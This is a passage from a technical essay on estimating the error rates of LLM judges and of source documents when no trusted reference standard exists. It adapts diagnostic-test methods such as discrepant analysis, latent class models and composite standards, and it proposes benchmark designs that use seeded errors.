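The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well. The FDA considers this necessary for an unbiased estimate, along with a resolver that is itself a proper reference standard. It also warns that the usual formulas for sensitivity and specificity don't apply to such a sample, because each rechecked agreement represents many that weren't rechecked.

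In the worked example, suppose the expert rechecks all 115 disagreements and a random 200 of the 885 agreements. Seven of the 200 turn out to be shared errors. Each sampled agreement represents 885/200, or about 4.4, of the agreements, so roughly 31 of the 885 are wrong. The corrected score is (885 − 31 + 20) / 1,000, or 87.4%, almost exactly the true value.

The margin of error depends on the size of the sample:

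| Agreements rechecked | Total rechecked | 95% margin on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 | Unknown bias, here 3 points |
| 100 | 215 | ±3.0 points |
| 200 | 315 | ±2.0 points |
| 300 | 415 | ±1.5 points |

An evaluator who ignored the original key and had the expert grade a random sample would need about 525 questions for a two-point margin. Splitting the questions into agreements and disagreements first reduces this to 315, because errors are rare among the agreements and a low error rate takes fewer questions to estimate to a given margin.

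Hawkins and colleagues report a similar saving in an invented example with 3,000 specimens. Applying a perfect resolver to 200 specimens from each of the four cells of the table, 800 in all, gave as precise an estimate of sensitivity as using the resolver alone on about 1,450 specimens. Alonzo and Pepe calculate that, in the chlamydia data, using PCR on half of the specimens that were negative on both other tests would increase the standard error of the sensitivity by just 15%.

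If the expert checks 100 random agreements and finds no shared errors, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of all agreements are wrong. In the example, the remaining overstatement would then be at most 2.6 points. With a sample of 30, the limit would be about 8 points.

In their 2019 review, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues write that more research is needed on whether rechecking a sample of agreements removes enough of the bias. Random sampling removes it if the resolver is always right, but a resolver that makes the same mistakes as the model will confirm them. A stronger language model trained on similar text is therefore a poor substitute for a person who checks primary documents.

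### Combining several imperfect standards

Researchers can also combine two or more imperfect tests into a *composite reference standard*, using a rule they fix in advance and leaving out the test they want to evaluate. Under an "either" rule, a patient counts as having the condition if at least one component is positive. This catches more cases but also includes every component's false positives. Under a "both" rule, every component must be positive, which removes most false positives but misses more cases.

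Alonzo and Pepe propose the "either" rule for chlamydia because culture and PCR both rarely give false positives. In their data, 29 specimens were positive on at least one of the two, and the immunoassay had detected 24 of these, a sensitivity of 82.8%. They also show that this estimate depends heavily on the large group that discrepant analysis does not recheck. If PCR had been positive for nine of those 294 specimens instead of two, the sensitivity would have been 66.7%.

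Subtil and colleagues compare the rules mathematically. One of their examples has a new test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and two reference tests that each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. The prevalence is 10% and all errors are independent. Their formulas give the following results:

| Reference standard | Its own sensitivity and specificity | New test's apparent sensitivity (true value 90%) | New test's apparent specificity (true value 90%) |
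|---|---|---|---|
| One reference test | 60%, 95% | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Either test positive | 84%, 90% | 49.1% | 88.5% |
| Both tests positive | 36%, 99.8% | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| Discrepant analysis | Depends on the new test | 93.8% | 89.5% |

The "either" rule gives a worse estimate of sensitivity than a single test. Only 10% of patients have the condition, so the extra false positives outnumber the extra cases it finds. The "both" rule misses nearly two thirds of real cases, but it estimates sensitivity much better because almost all the cases it identifies are genuine. It gives the worst estimate of specificity because it classifies the missed cases as healthy. The better rule therefore depends on which measure matters more and how common the condition is.

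Discrepant analysis comes closest to the truth on both measures here, which is its defenders' strongest argument. But Subtil and colleagues note that overstating a medical test's accuracy is more serious than understating it. The result also depends on the new test and the first reference test making errors independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, discrepant analysis overestimates sensitivity even more.

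A faithfulness standard can combine several judges. Suppose two judges each have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%, their errors are independent, and 3% of claims are unfaithful. If the standard counts a claim as unfaithful when either judge flags it, it catches 98% of unfaithful claims, but only about a third of the claims it flags are unfaithful. If both judges must flag a claim, 96% of the flagged claims are unfaithful, but the standard misses 28% of unfaithful claims.

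Judges' errors are less independent when the source is wrong, because two judges with the same stored knowledge may both reject a claim that faithfully copies the source's mistake. When both do, requiring them to agree before flagging a claim won't prevent the false flag, and neither will adding more judges with the same knowledge. Judges that check claims differently, such as a language model and a program that searches the source for matching names and dates, are less likely to make the same mistake.

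Medical researchers who compare several tests often evaluate each one against the others. *Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests* evaluated four DNA or RNA tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea in turn, counting a specimen as positive if at least two of the other three tests were positive. An evaluator could compare four judges in the same way. This keeps each judge out of its own reference standard, but a judge that is right when the other three share a mistake will still be marked wrong.

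Evaluators who measure truth can combine sources instead of judges. If two sources are each wrong about 5% of statements and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about at most 0.25%. If one source copied from the other, the figure could still be 5%, and treating their agreement as confirmation would only add false confidence. Extra sources don't help measure faithfulness to a single document, because they can reveal its errors but can't change what it contains.

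### Panels that see the answer first

If no test or combination of tests is good enough to serve as the standard, researchers can ask a panel of experts to decide who has the condition. The FDA advises them to establish the standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any specimens. If the panel uses those results, they become part of the standard used to judge the test. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman list this *incorporation bias* as one of five main biases in studies of test accuracy in their guide for emergency physicians. Discrepant analysis also has a form of this bias, because the new test's result determines which patients get the resolver.

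The same thing happens when reviewers see a detector's verdict before they label a claim. In the earlier example, a detector and the annotators each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, with independent errors and a prevalence of 10%. If the annotators see the detector's verdict and adopt it without further thought for a random half of the claims, the detector's apparent sensitivity rises from 62% to 81%, and its apparent specificity from 94% to 97%, above the true 95%. Checking the labels' accuracy alone would not reveal this, because the detector has the same error rates as the annotators, so the labels are just as accurate as before.

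Reviewers who recheck a model's disagreements with a key are especially at risk of being misled, since they usually see the model's answer and reasoning. In the benchmark example, the model is wrong on 95 sound questions. If fluent but mistaken arguments persuade the reviewers in a tenth of these cases, the rechecked score rises from 90.5% to about 91.5%, four points above the true score.

Reviewers who can't see the model's answer may miss mistakes in the key that the answer would have helped them find. They can avoid most of this problem by recording their own answer before comparing it with the model's. Alternatively, they can judge the model's answer and the key's side by side, in random order and without knowing which is which.

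## Can error rates be estimated when no standard is trusted?

The corrections described so far need something the evaluator trusts, such as human labels or an expert who rechecks answers. *Latent class analysis* needs only the results of several imperfect tests on the same cases. It treats the true state of each case as unobserved, or latent, and estimates the tests' error rates from how often they agree. If two judges make unrelated mistakes but still flag many of the same claims, the claims themselves must differ in some way, and the evaluator assumes that difference is faithfulness. Lim and colleagues used this method to estimate how many melioidosis infections bacterial culture misses.

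### Two judges and two sets of claims

When two judges check a set of claims, each claim falls into one of four groups: both judges flag it, only judge 1 does, only judge 2 does, or neither does. The four proportions add up to 100%, so only three are independent. Three numbers are too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of unfaithful claims. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, solved this problem by adding a second population. It supplies three more numbers but adds only one unknown, its own share of unfaithful claims, so there are now six numbers and six unknowns.

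The solution depends on three conditions. The tests must err independently, given the true state of each case. The prevalence must differ between the populations. Each test must also have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, as *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) states.

Suppose judge 1 has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%, and judge 2 has 75% and 95%. They check a low-rate set, in which 5% of claims are unfaithful, and a high-rate set, in which 30% are. The evaluator knows none of these figures and sees only the following proportions:

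| | Low-rate set | High-rate set |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag the claim | 0.0333 | 0.1923 |
| Only judge 1 flags it | 0.0377 | 0.0837 |
| Only judge 2 flags it | 0.0517 | 0.0677 |
| Neither flags it | 0.8773 | 0.6563 |

Hui and Walter estimate the unknowns by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed counts most probable. When the proportions are exact, ordinary algebra gives the same answer.

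1. Find how much each judge's flag rate rises between the sets. Judge 1 flags 0.071 of the low-rate set and 0.276 of the high-rate set, a rise of $d_1=0.205$. Judge 2 goes from 0.085 to 0.260, a rise of $d_2=0.175$. A judge's false alarms on faithful claims cancel out of this difference, which leaves $d_1=DJ_1$ and $d_2=DJ_2$, where $D$ is the difference between the two unfaithfulness rates and $J$ is each judge's Youden index.

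2. Find how much more often both judges flag a claim than chance would predict. This is 0.0333 − 0.071 × 0.085 = 0.02727 in the low-rate set and 0.1923 − 0.276 × 0.260 = 0.12054 in the high-rate set. If the judges err independently, this excess equals $p(1-p)J_1J_2$, where $p$ is the set's unfaithfulness rate.

3. Divide each excess by $d_1d_2$, which is 0.03588. The Youden indices cancel, leaving $A=p(1-p)/D^2$. This is $A_L=0.76$ for the low-rate set and $A_H=3.36$ for the high-rate set.

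4. Solve for the two rates:

$$D=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2(A_L+A_H)+(A_H-A_L)^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{16}}=0.25$$

$$p_L+p_H=1-D(A_H-A_L)=0.35$$

The rates are therefore 5% and 30%.

5. Recover the judges' error rates. Judge 1's Youden index is 0.205 / 0.25 = 0.82. Its false-alarm rate is 0.071 − 0.05 × 0.82 = 0.03, which gives a specificity of 97% and a sensitivity of 0.82 + 0.03 = 85%. The same steps give judge 2's 95% and 75%.

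The square root in step 4 could also be negative. That solution swaps "faithful" and "unfaithful", giving rates of 95% and 70% and making both judges worse than chance. The evaluator has to rule it out by assuming that the judges are better than chance.

With 1,000 claims in each set, the estimate for the low-rate set has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.1 percentage points. An evaluator would need about 420 human labels to get the same precision, and avoiding that labeling is the method's main advantage.

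The weakness of this method is that it uses all six numbers to estimate the six unknowns, leaving none to test the three conditions. Unless the equations give an impossible value, the estimates will reproduce the observed proportions exactly, whether or not the conditions hold.

### When a judge's accuracy differs between the sets

An evaluator studying source errors might use claims about accurate documents as one set and claims about documents containing false statements as the other. The rate of unfaithful claims will probably differ between the sets, because models silently correct some of the false statements. But judges tend to reject faithful copies of statements they believe are wrong, so the judges' specificity also differs between the sets.

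The table below shows what the equations give if both judges' specificity falls to 85% in the high-rate set and nothing else changes. It also includes two cases in which the judges' errors are correlated.

| What actually happens | Rate, low-rate set | Rate, high-rate set | Judge 1: sensitivity, specificity | Judge 2: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 5.0% | 30.0% | 85.0%, 97.0% | 75.0%, 95.0% |
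| Specificity falls to 85% in the high-rate set | 8.4% | 53.1% | 66.3%, 98.3% | 58.7%, 96.1% |
| Errors have a correlation of 0.3 | 6.2% | 29.0% | 91.5%, 98.5% | 80.6%, 96.3% |
| Errors have a correlation of 0.56 | 6.9% | 28.2% | 97.0%, 99.6% | 85.2%, 97.2% |

In the second row, the estimated unfaithfulness rate for the false documents is 53%, though the true rate is 30%. Every figure is plausible, and together they fit the data perfectly. A larger change in accuracy sometimes produces an impossible estimate. If judge 1's sensitivity falls to 50% and its specificity to 70% on the false documents, and judge 2's fall to 60% and 80%, the equations give judge 1 a specificity of 103%.

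Other ways of forming the two sets have similar problems. If the sets are split by length, a judge's accuracy may differ between them. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third but only 18% to 48% of those in the longest. Fiedler found that a judge can also be much less accurate on one language model's answers than on another's, so using two models' outputs as the sets can have the same problem. A random split would keep each judge's accuracy the same, but it would also make the two unfaithfulness rates equal, so $D$ would be zero and the equations would have no solution.

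### Using three or more judges

A third judge removes the need for a second set. Three judges produce eight patterns of verdicts and so seven free proportions, which matches the seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and one unfaithfulness rate). Ameur and colleagues give the equations for this case. Let $c_{12}$, $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$ be the excess agreement between each pair of judges, and let $T$ be the corresponding three-way quantity, the average product of the three verdicts' deviations from their means. If the judges err independently,

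$$\frac{T^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}}=\frac{(1-2p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The judges' accuracy again cancels, leaving only the unfaithfulness rate $p$. As before, the evaluator has to assume the judges are better than chance.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a version of this idea that works for any number of raters. Their method starts with a guess at the true labels, often the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates against that guess. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each label is, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. Researchers now use the method to combine verdicts from language-model judges.

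Using a single set removes the need for accuracy to stay constant between sets, but mixing sound and false documents within that set breaks conditional independence. Suppose two judges wrongly flag 3% of faithful claims about sound material and 50% of faithful copies of source errors, and a tenth of the faithful claims are such copies. Even if the judges err independently within each group, their errors across all faithful claims have a correlation of about 0.28, because both judges err more often on the copied errors.

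### What happens when judges share errors

Latent class analysis attributes all agreement between judges beyond chance to whether the claims are faithful. If judges make the same mistakes, the analysis counts those mistakes as evidence of accuracy. In the last row of the table above, judge 1 appears to catch 97% of unfaithful claims but actually catches 85%. The estimated unfaithfulness rates are closer to the truth, but an evaluator who used the inflated accuracy to correct scores on other data would correct too little.

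If the judges share a strong enough habit, the latent class may be something other than faithfulness. Suppose three judges ignore the source and check each claim against accurate stored knowledge, with occasional independent slips. Their errors are independent given whether the claim is false, so the equations correctly give the share of false claims rather than unfaithful ones. The analysis would therefore rank model B from the earlier hypothetical ahead of model A, although model A is more faithful. The verdicts would not reveal the mistake, and adding more claims or more judges of this kind would not correct it.

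Medical researchers have studied shared errors for decades, but applied studies often don't test for them. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014) reviewed 64 applications of the method. Of these, 61% assumed conditional independence, and 28% reported nothing that would let a reader check the model's assumptions or performance.

In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) used simulations to show how wrongly assuming that tests err independently can distort estimates. Each dataset had 500 people and five tests. Four resembled antibody tests, and the fifth resembled bacterial culture and erred independently of the others. When the antibody tests shared errors among infected people, an analysis that assumed independence produced 95% intervals for culture's specificity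 that contained the true value in only 8% of datasets, even though culture didn't share those errors. If the same infections are easy for all the antibody tests to detect, a correct culture result that differs from theirs can look like an error.

Treating culture as perfect was even worse than assuming independence, because it produced intervals for the antibody tests' specificity that never contained the true value. Allowing for shared errors among infected people raised the 8% to 97%.

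### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to add two covariance terms for each pair of tests, one for cases that have the condition and one for cases that don't. Each term is another unknown, so with two judges and two sets there are eight unknowns but only six free proportions. With five judges and one set, there are 31 free proportions and 11 basic unknowns. The ten pairs of judges add 20 covariance terms, which brings the unknowns to 31 and leaves no free proportions for checking the fit.

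*Random effects* need fewer unknowns. They assume that each case has a hidden trait, such as the severity of an infection, that makes several tests more or less likely to detect it. For claims, the trait might be how subtly the wording differs from the source. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, applied this approach to five tests for campylobacter, a cause of food poisoning, on 623 stool samples. All five tests were positive for 41 patients. The independence model predicted 34 and failed the goodness-of-fit tests. A model with a shared trait for the three tests that use antibodies predicted 40 and narrowly passed the goodness-of-fit tests.

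Under the model with the shared trait, culture had a sensitivity of 82% (interval 70% to 90%). Asselineau and colleagues could detect the shared errors because five tests provide more data than the model needs to estimate its unknowns. But only 17 of the 32 possible patterns of test results occurred, and only ten occurred in at least three patients, so the usual formulas for judging fit were unreliable. The team had to simulate 500 datasets to find out how much mismatch to expect by chance. They also used biological knowledge to decide which tests might share errors.

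The choice of random effects can change the estimates. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed the Thai melioidosis data with several versions of the model. Culture's estimated sensitivity was 61% assuming independent errors, 60% allowing shared errors among infected patients, 74% allowing them among uninfected patients, and 67% allowing both. The last version fitted best, but in their simulations it failed to produce reliable estimates in 3% to 13% of datasets and made estimates of culture's accuracy noticeably less precise.

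A model with a single shared trait can also be too simple. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to compare such a model with one that gives every pair of tests its own correlation. The shared-trait model did acceptably on data simulated from that same model, but when correlations varied widely between pairs, it sometimes did worse than assuming independence. The more flexible model did better overall, but it relies more on *prior information*, the researcher's initial assumptions about plausible values.

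Prior information can make up for missing data, but it can also determine the result. Cerullo and colleagues calculate that the prior used by Keddie and colleagues implied a typical correlation of 0.23, with a 95% range from 0 to 0.82, and object that no one had justified it. In medicine, the biology of a test often supports a strong prior. For example, culture rarely grows bacteria that aren't there, so its specificity must be close to 100%. A language-model judge has no comparable guarantee, especially when the source is false.

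### How many independent votes does a panel hold?

Evaluators can measure shared errors directly if they have trusted labels for some claims. A common summary is the effective number of votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with independent errors hold nine votes, while nine that always err together hold one. As the panel grows, the figure approaches $1/\bar\rho$, so adding similar judges soon stops helping.

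Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether a premise supports, contradicts or leaves open a conclusion, a task close to judging faithfulness. Each of the 1,000 items in the main dataset had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

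Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous items, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the panel had only 2.7 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label. Shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement left a correlation of 0.06, so this measure of difficulty explains little of the 0.39 correlation. The cause hardly matters for latent class analysis, because shared difficulty violates the assumption of conditional independence as much as shared training does.

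Other panels give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check e-commerce labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked each of seven small and medium-sized models ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer.

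| | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Zhang and Martinez | 10 repeats of one model | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–1.8 |

A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel was more accurate than any of its members. The formula describes how precisely the panel's average error reflects independent evidence, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

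Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Kohli found a difference of only 0.05, and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different developers. Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier models from different companies. The models were right about 92% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

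Pairing strong judges with weak ones worked better, because errors by frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of just 0.07 in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. A correlation this low suits latent class analysis, but the open-weight judges were right only about two thirds of the time, so their verdicts carry little information and the resulting estimates would be imprecise.

None of these experiments gave the judges deliberately false sources, where shared stored knowledge could well make the correlations higher.

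### Modelling the dependence between judges

Zhang and Martinez show that ignoring shared errors can lead an evaluator to underestimate error rates. They treated the ten answers from each model as ten tests and applied a latent class model that assumed independence. A model usually gives the same verdict all ten times, and the analysis treated this consistency as evidence of accuracy. It underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, with a median shortfall of 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate contained the value calculated from human labels.

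Their remedy adds one parameter for the correlation between repeated answers, which raises the minimum number of answers per item from three to five. On a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, about 90% of the new intervals for the false-acceptance rate contained the true value. But the intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average, often too wide to show how good the judge was. The new model also still underestimates error when the correlation is high. In simulations with ten answers per item and a true total error rate of 25%, its estimate was 10 points too low at a correlation of 0.75 and 19 points too low at 0.90. Many of the real judges had correlations in this range.

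A second approach models how judges' votes depend on one another. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a model from physics in which each pair of judges has a parameter for how strongly they tend to vote together. The parameters can differ between true and false cases. This lets the method give less weight to agreement between judges that usually agree anyway.

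With six judges and no labels for training, this method was right 90% of the time about whether a passage answers a question, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumes the judges are independent. On news summaries, half of which contained planted inconsistencies, the method was right 68% of the time and the weighted vote 61%. The gain is useful, but guessing would be right about 50% of the time on the summaries, so the method is still far from a trustworthy standard of faithfulness.

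Kohli is more pessimistic about improving on a majority vote. On the main dataset, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, less often than a majority vote. Across four datasets, neither it nor weighting judges by their accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose judges made independent errors. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a majority vote on another. Kohli didn't test the method of Balasubramanian and colleagues, so the results don't directly conflict. Modelling dependence between judges can reduce double counting, but if every judge misses the same error, reweighting their votes won't reveal it.

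These comparisons also measure how well a method labels individual claims. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report whether their model recovers each judge's sensitivity and specificity, and an evaluator would need those rates to correct a score.

### What remains if the judges' errors can depend on each other in any way?

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* proves that if nothing is assumed about the judges' accuracy or how their errors depend on each other, their verdicts do not narrow down the true unfaithfulness rate at all. In the low-rate set from the worked example, 3.33% of claims are flagged by both judges, 87.73% by neither, and the rest by only one. If these four verdict patterns occur in the same proportions among faithful and unfaithful claims, the observed results would be the same whether the unfaithfulness rate were 90% or any other value from 0% to 100%. The same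 argument works for any number of judges.

Adding the assumption that unfaithful claims receive at least as many flags as faithful ones doesn't help, because the numbers could still be equal, and the flags would then not distinguish the two kinds of claim. Nobody doubts that good judges do better than this, but the evidence has to come from something other than their own verdicts.

Even rough outside evidence narrows the range. In the paper's example, experts had labelled 65% of 1,000 responses toxic. GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1% against those labels. If an evaluator treats these figures as minimums, the true rate must be between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for sampling error in the judges' accuracy widens this to 46.8–74.4%. Adding verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 didn't narrow the range, because both were less accurate and the calculation didn't require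 their errors to be independent.

The evaluator should also keep each judge's verdict, not just the number of flags. With only vote counts, the range in this example becomes 34.8–73.1%, because the evaluator can no longer give GPT-4's verdicts more weight.

As a compromise for panels of three judges, Ameur and colleagues suggest assuming that the errors are nearly independent and limiting how far they can depart from independence. In a simulated example with a true success rate of 52.5%, assuming full independence gave an estimate of 50.2%. Setting the limit at the actual amount of dependence gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%, and setting it at half that amount gave 45.7% to 54.7%. The limit can't be determined from the three judges' verdicts, so the evaluator needs human labels or other outside evidence.

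If human labels are available, using them directly is usually better. In another simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the three-judge method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more dependent. The average error of a method that used human labels for a random 10% of cases stayed below 1 point throughout. They recommend random human checks as the main method and a judge panel to test how much the result depends on its assumptions. In the Hui–Walter example, about 420 human labels would give the same precision without any assumptions about the judges.

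## How can an evaluation be designed to keep the two kinds of error apart?

An evaluator who adds known errors to a document can check a model's claims separately against the document and against the truth. The design below uses these seeded errors to measure how a model handles a mistaken source, and a sample of ordinary documents to estimate how often sources are mistaken.

### Write every passage in two versions

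Each passage needs a correct version and a false version that differ only in the seeded error. Wang and colleagues made their false passages by replacing every mention of the right answer, including aliases, with a wrong one and changing nothing else. They excluded passages where a trace of the right answer remained, the grammar broke, or the change created an unintended contradiction.

They also checked the results by having two language models screen every item. The models flagged 266, and a person read each of those and removed 64. In a later audit of 150 items, both annotators accepted 149. Such checks matter because some swaps don't create an error. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) warns that replacing a diagnosis or treatment with a similar-sounding term can produce a phrase that is still clinically accurate.

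The sound version shows how the model behaves without the error, which the false version alone cannot show. Suppose a model's summaries omit the statement being tested for 40 of 100 sound versions and 55 of 100 false ones. The error then accounts for about 15 of the 55 omissions, perhaps because the model tends to leave out statements it treats as doubtful.

### Include facts that the model and the judge don't know

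A model can correct an error only if its stored knowledge includes the fact or the rest of the passage reveals the error. Likewise, a judge's stored knowledge distorts its verdicts mainly on the facts it includes. The evaluator should ask both the model and the judge about each fact without showing them the passage, using several wordings, and sort the facts by their answers.

| | The judge knows the fact | The judge doesn't know the fact |
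|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the fact** | The model may correct the error, and the judge may misgrade the result | The model may correct the error, and the judge has to rely on the passage |
| **The model doesn't know the fact** | The model mostly copies the error, so frequent flags point to a biased judge | Neither has relevant knowledge, which gives a baseline |

Evaluators can draw facts the models don't know from obscure records and from events after the models' training. Wang and colleagues scored only facts that the model knows. That suits a study of how false passages override knowledge, but the resulting rates don't apply to a document collection full of facts the model has never encountered.

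### Code every claim against the source and against the world

One annotator should compare each claim with the passage without seeing the true value, and another should compare it with the true value without seeing the passage. This makes it harder for a judgement about truth to influence the faithfulness label.

The evaluator then records what happened to each seeded error. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) reports a real mistake that can serve as an example. A Wikipedia table dated the title of Duke of Châtellerault to 1492 instead of 1515.

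| Treatment | What the model writes | Supported by the source? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | "The title dates from 1492" | Yes | No |
| Silently corrected | "The title dates from 1515" | No | Yes |
| Flagged | "The table gives 1492, but the title dates from 1515" | First claim yes, second no | Both claims yes |
| Omitted | No date | No claim to code | No claim to code |
| Replaced by a new error | "The title dates from 1551" | No | No |

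How the model treats a source error needs its own record, because an omission leaves no claim to code and a flagged correction produces two claims. The string search that Li and colleagues used can sort many outputs with little effort, but a person or a judge still has to read those that contain both values or neither.

### A benchmark with four categories

Perez's geographic benchmark, from September 2026, uses two-way coding. A program uses open map data to compute a *brief*, a short set of figures about a neighbourhood. A model then answers three questions about the neighbourhood. Annotators split its answers into claims and sort the claims into four categories.

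| Category | Meaning | Example, if the brief lists 79 restaurants and no transport |
|---|---|---|
| Brief-true | Reports the brief correctly or draws a fair inference from it | "79 restaurants" |
| Brief-false | Misreports the brief | "Over 90 restaurants" |
| Recall | Adds a correct or defensible fact from outside | The neighbourhood's name |
| Hallucination | Adds outside content that is false, unverifiable or contrary to the brief | "Three metro stations" |

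The scheme separates misreading from invention, but it treats the brief as true even when the brief is wrong. Suppose the map data lacked a supermarket that exists. A model that reported no supermarket would be labeled "brief-true", and one that named the real supermarket would be labeled "hallucination". Perez plants a falsehood in each case, but puts it in the user's question, for example by praising the nearby supermarkets when the brief lists none. To study source errors, an evaluator could alter a figure in the brief and add a separate label for whether the answer is true.

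An annotation guide also has to specify how to label a claim that follows from an earlier false one. In Perez's results, a human annotator and the judge, Claude Fable 5.1, agreed on 85% of 2,203 claims, and 51 of their 330 disagreements were about claims of this kind. The human marked them false, while the judge assessed each one on its own and accepted it. Seeded errors will often produce such claims, so the guide should tell annotators to mark them as resting on the source error.

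Some models accepted a planted falsehood in one run and rejected it in another. Perez therefore ran every conversation ten times.

### Why seeded errors may not behave like natural ones

Most seeded errors replace one name or number with another. Of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected from Wikipedia, 55% were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. A model that detects a swapped name could easily miss a year that is off by one. An evaluator who seeds errors in encyclopedia articles could match this pattern by changing a number by one in about a quarter of cases.

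Natural errors also have causes that a random swap doesn't reproduce. The false date for the Châtellerault title is the duke's birth year, so an editor may have copied the wrong figure. Speech recognition confuses words that sound alike, such as "fifteen" and "fifty". In hospital notes, a true statement can become false when a doctor copies it forward after the treatment has changed.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, checked copied text in 173 intensive-care notes against records such as test results and medication logs. Of the 521 errors they found, 61% were omissions, 28% were statements that conflicted with the records, and 11% were outdated statements. Replacing values in a note would imitate only the conflicting statements. The section on assessment and treatment plans contained 86% of the errors.

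A seeded error may also contradict the rest of the document. If an evaluator changes a person's birth year but leaves the year of death and age at death unchanged, a model can work out the right birth year without any stored knowledge. The document then supports two answers, so the faithfulness label becomes ambiguous.

Natural errors sometimes leave similar clues. In *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function*, O’Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 correct automatic transcripts of surgical case reports. It changed the garbled "flucocytosine" to the antibiotic flucloxacillin, which fitted the infection in the report. But it left "6%" where the speaker had read "60%", because nothing in the text revealed the mistake. Evaluators should record whether the surrounding text exposes each error, and report the two groups separately.

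Invented material can be easier for a model than real material. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three AI scribes, programs that draft medical notes from consultations. Some consultations were scripts containing details that scribes tend to mishandle. Reviewers confirmed at least one failure in 18% of the notes from these scripts and in 43% of those from recorded British consultations with actors as patients. The two sets differ in more than the planted details, but the result is a good reason to test seeded and natural errors side by side.

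### How often are real sources wrong?

An evaluator needs a random sample to estimate how common natural errors are, and a targeted search to collect enough of them for testing. To estimate the rate, Semnani and colleagues drew 700 random facts from Wikipedia. An AI search tool flagged 44 as possibly contradicting another Wikipedia fact, and people confirmed 23. To collect examples, they filtered 89,300 facts down to likely candidates, and annotators confirmed 331 contradictions among the final 955. That share is high because of the filtering, so it doesn't estimate the rate in Wikipedia as a whole.

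Grattan and colleagues provide a count of errors in medical notes, drawn from records. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, asked patients who had read their own notes about errors in them. O'Kane and colleagues provide error rates for eight speech transcription systems, tested on 100 surgical case reports that one person read aloud under controlled conditions.

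| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Facts that contradict another Wikipedia fact | At least 3.3% |
| Intensive-care notes | Notes with at least one error in copied text | 86% |
| Outpatient visit notes | Patients who read a note and reported a mistake | About 20% |
| Automatic transcripts | Transcripts with a clinically significant error | 30% to 68%, depending on the system |

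None of these figures measures $e$, the share of a model's claims that rest on a source error. The medical figures count whole documents or patients, and long documents have more chances to contain an error. If a document has 50 statements and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the document has a 64% chance of containing at least one error.

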